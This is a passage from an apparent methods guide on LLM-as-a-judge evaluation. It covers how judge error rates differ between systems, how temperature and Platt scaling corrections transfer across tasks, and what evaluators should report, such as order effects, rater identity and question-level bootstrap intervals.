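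### Judges whose errors depend on the system

Each correction so far assumes that the labelled pairs reveal the errors the judge makes on the rest. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly when an evaluator measures the judge's error rates on one system's texts and applies them to another's. Two judges marked exam answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the results for one of the judges, Mistral Large.

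| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates shared between models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models made the original mistake much larger. Only PPI++ put Gemma ahead with any confidence, and it overstated the lead.

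The same danger exists for reports, so an evaluator should check that the judge's error rates are similar across systems before combining them. If the judge is barely better than guessing on one system's reports, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a correction that gives a better answer.

### Corrections on a different kind of text

An evaluator with a correction for market reports may want to reuse it for medical reviews. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, September 2026) tests this kind of reuse for corrections to judges' stated confidence. Thirteen judges gave the probability that a short answer was correct, on eight tasks ranging from mathematics to summarising. The researchers fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another, 1,176 times.

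Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides the log-odds of the stated probability by a constant T. With T = 2, a stated 95% becomes 81%, while 50% stays the same. Platt scaling also adds a constant, which can shift every probability up or down. The table shows how often a correction made the probabilities worse in the 448 main transfers.

| Correction | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 labels from the new task |
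|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

The paper's summary contrasts 34% with 9%, but those figures also come from different methods. New labels made only a small difference when temperature scaling was used in both cases, and the intervals overlap widely. Platt scaling transferred poorly to the new task, probably because its extra constant depends on how often answers to the original task were correct.

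Reusing a correction from another task looks riskier with better judges. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm in 55% of transfers. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities worse on average. Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved them and never did harm. A large difference in accuracy between two tasks did not reliably predict that a correction would fail.

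These were short answers marked right or wrong, mostly by small judges, so the harm rates may not apply to GPT judges of reports. But caution takes little work, since even 16 human verdicts on the new kind of report are more useful than assuming that an old correction still works. Temperature scaling doesn't change which verdicts have the highest confidence, and Platt scaling usually doesn't either, so the verdicts to send to people first stay the same.

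### What to publish

Readers can't interpret a win rate without knowing how the evaluator obtained it, because seemingly minor choices can change the verdicts. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), three judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. For one judge, 47.2% of 500 verdicts stayed the same when only its output format changed. Of the verdicts that switched winners, 146 went from A to B and 3 from B to A.

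The choice of human raters matters too. On pairs where most experts preferred one answer and most crowd workers preferred the other, all three judges agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts. A figure such as 70% agreement with people therefore means little unless the report says who those people were.

The table lists what to publish with a comparison of two systems.

| Item | What to report |
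|---|---|
| Mode | Separate, pairwise or batch; for a batch, its size and how the evaluator chose the reports in it |
| Judge and prompts | Exact model version, dates of the calls, settings, full prompts and output format |
| Order | Which orders the judge saw, how often the verdict changed, and how the evaluator combined the results |
| Repeats | Runs per report or pair, and how often they agreed |
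| Ties | Number of ties and failed calls, and accuracy both with and without them |
| Human sample | Who the raters were, how the evaluator chose the reports, each rater's verdicts, and how well the raters agreed |
| Result | Average score difference and win rate, before and after any correction |
| Intervals | The range for each result, and which sources of uncertainty it includes |

Confidence intervals should be calculated with each question as the unit, because ten runs on each of 40 questions are not 400 independent tests. The evaluator can draw 40 questions at random with replacement, keep all the runs for each, recalculate the result, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of those results is the 95% confidence interval. If the result includes a correction, the evaluator also has to redraw the human-labelled pairs each time.

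*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) proposes a reporting standard for judge scores and a rule for evaluators who try several prompts and keep the best. They should test the chosen prompt again on reports that weren't used to choose it, because its lead over the other prompts is usually partly due to luck.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) goes further and releases the judge's raw outputs, including responses that the software couldn't read, along with the human labels and the analysis scripts. A reader who would count ties differently or who distrusts the correction can use these files to recalculate the result.
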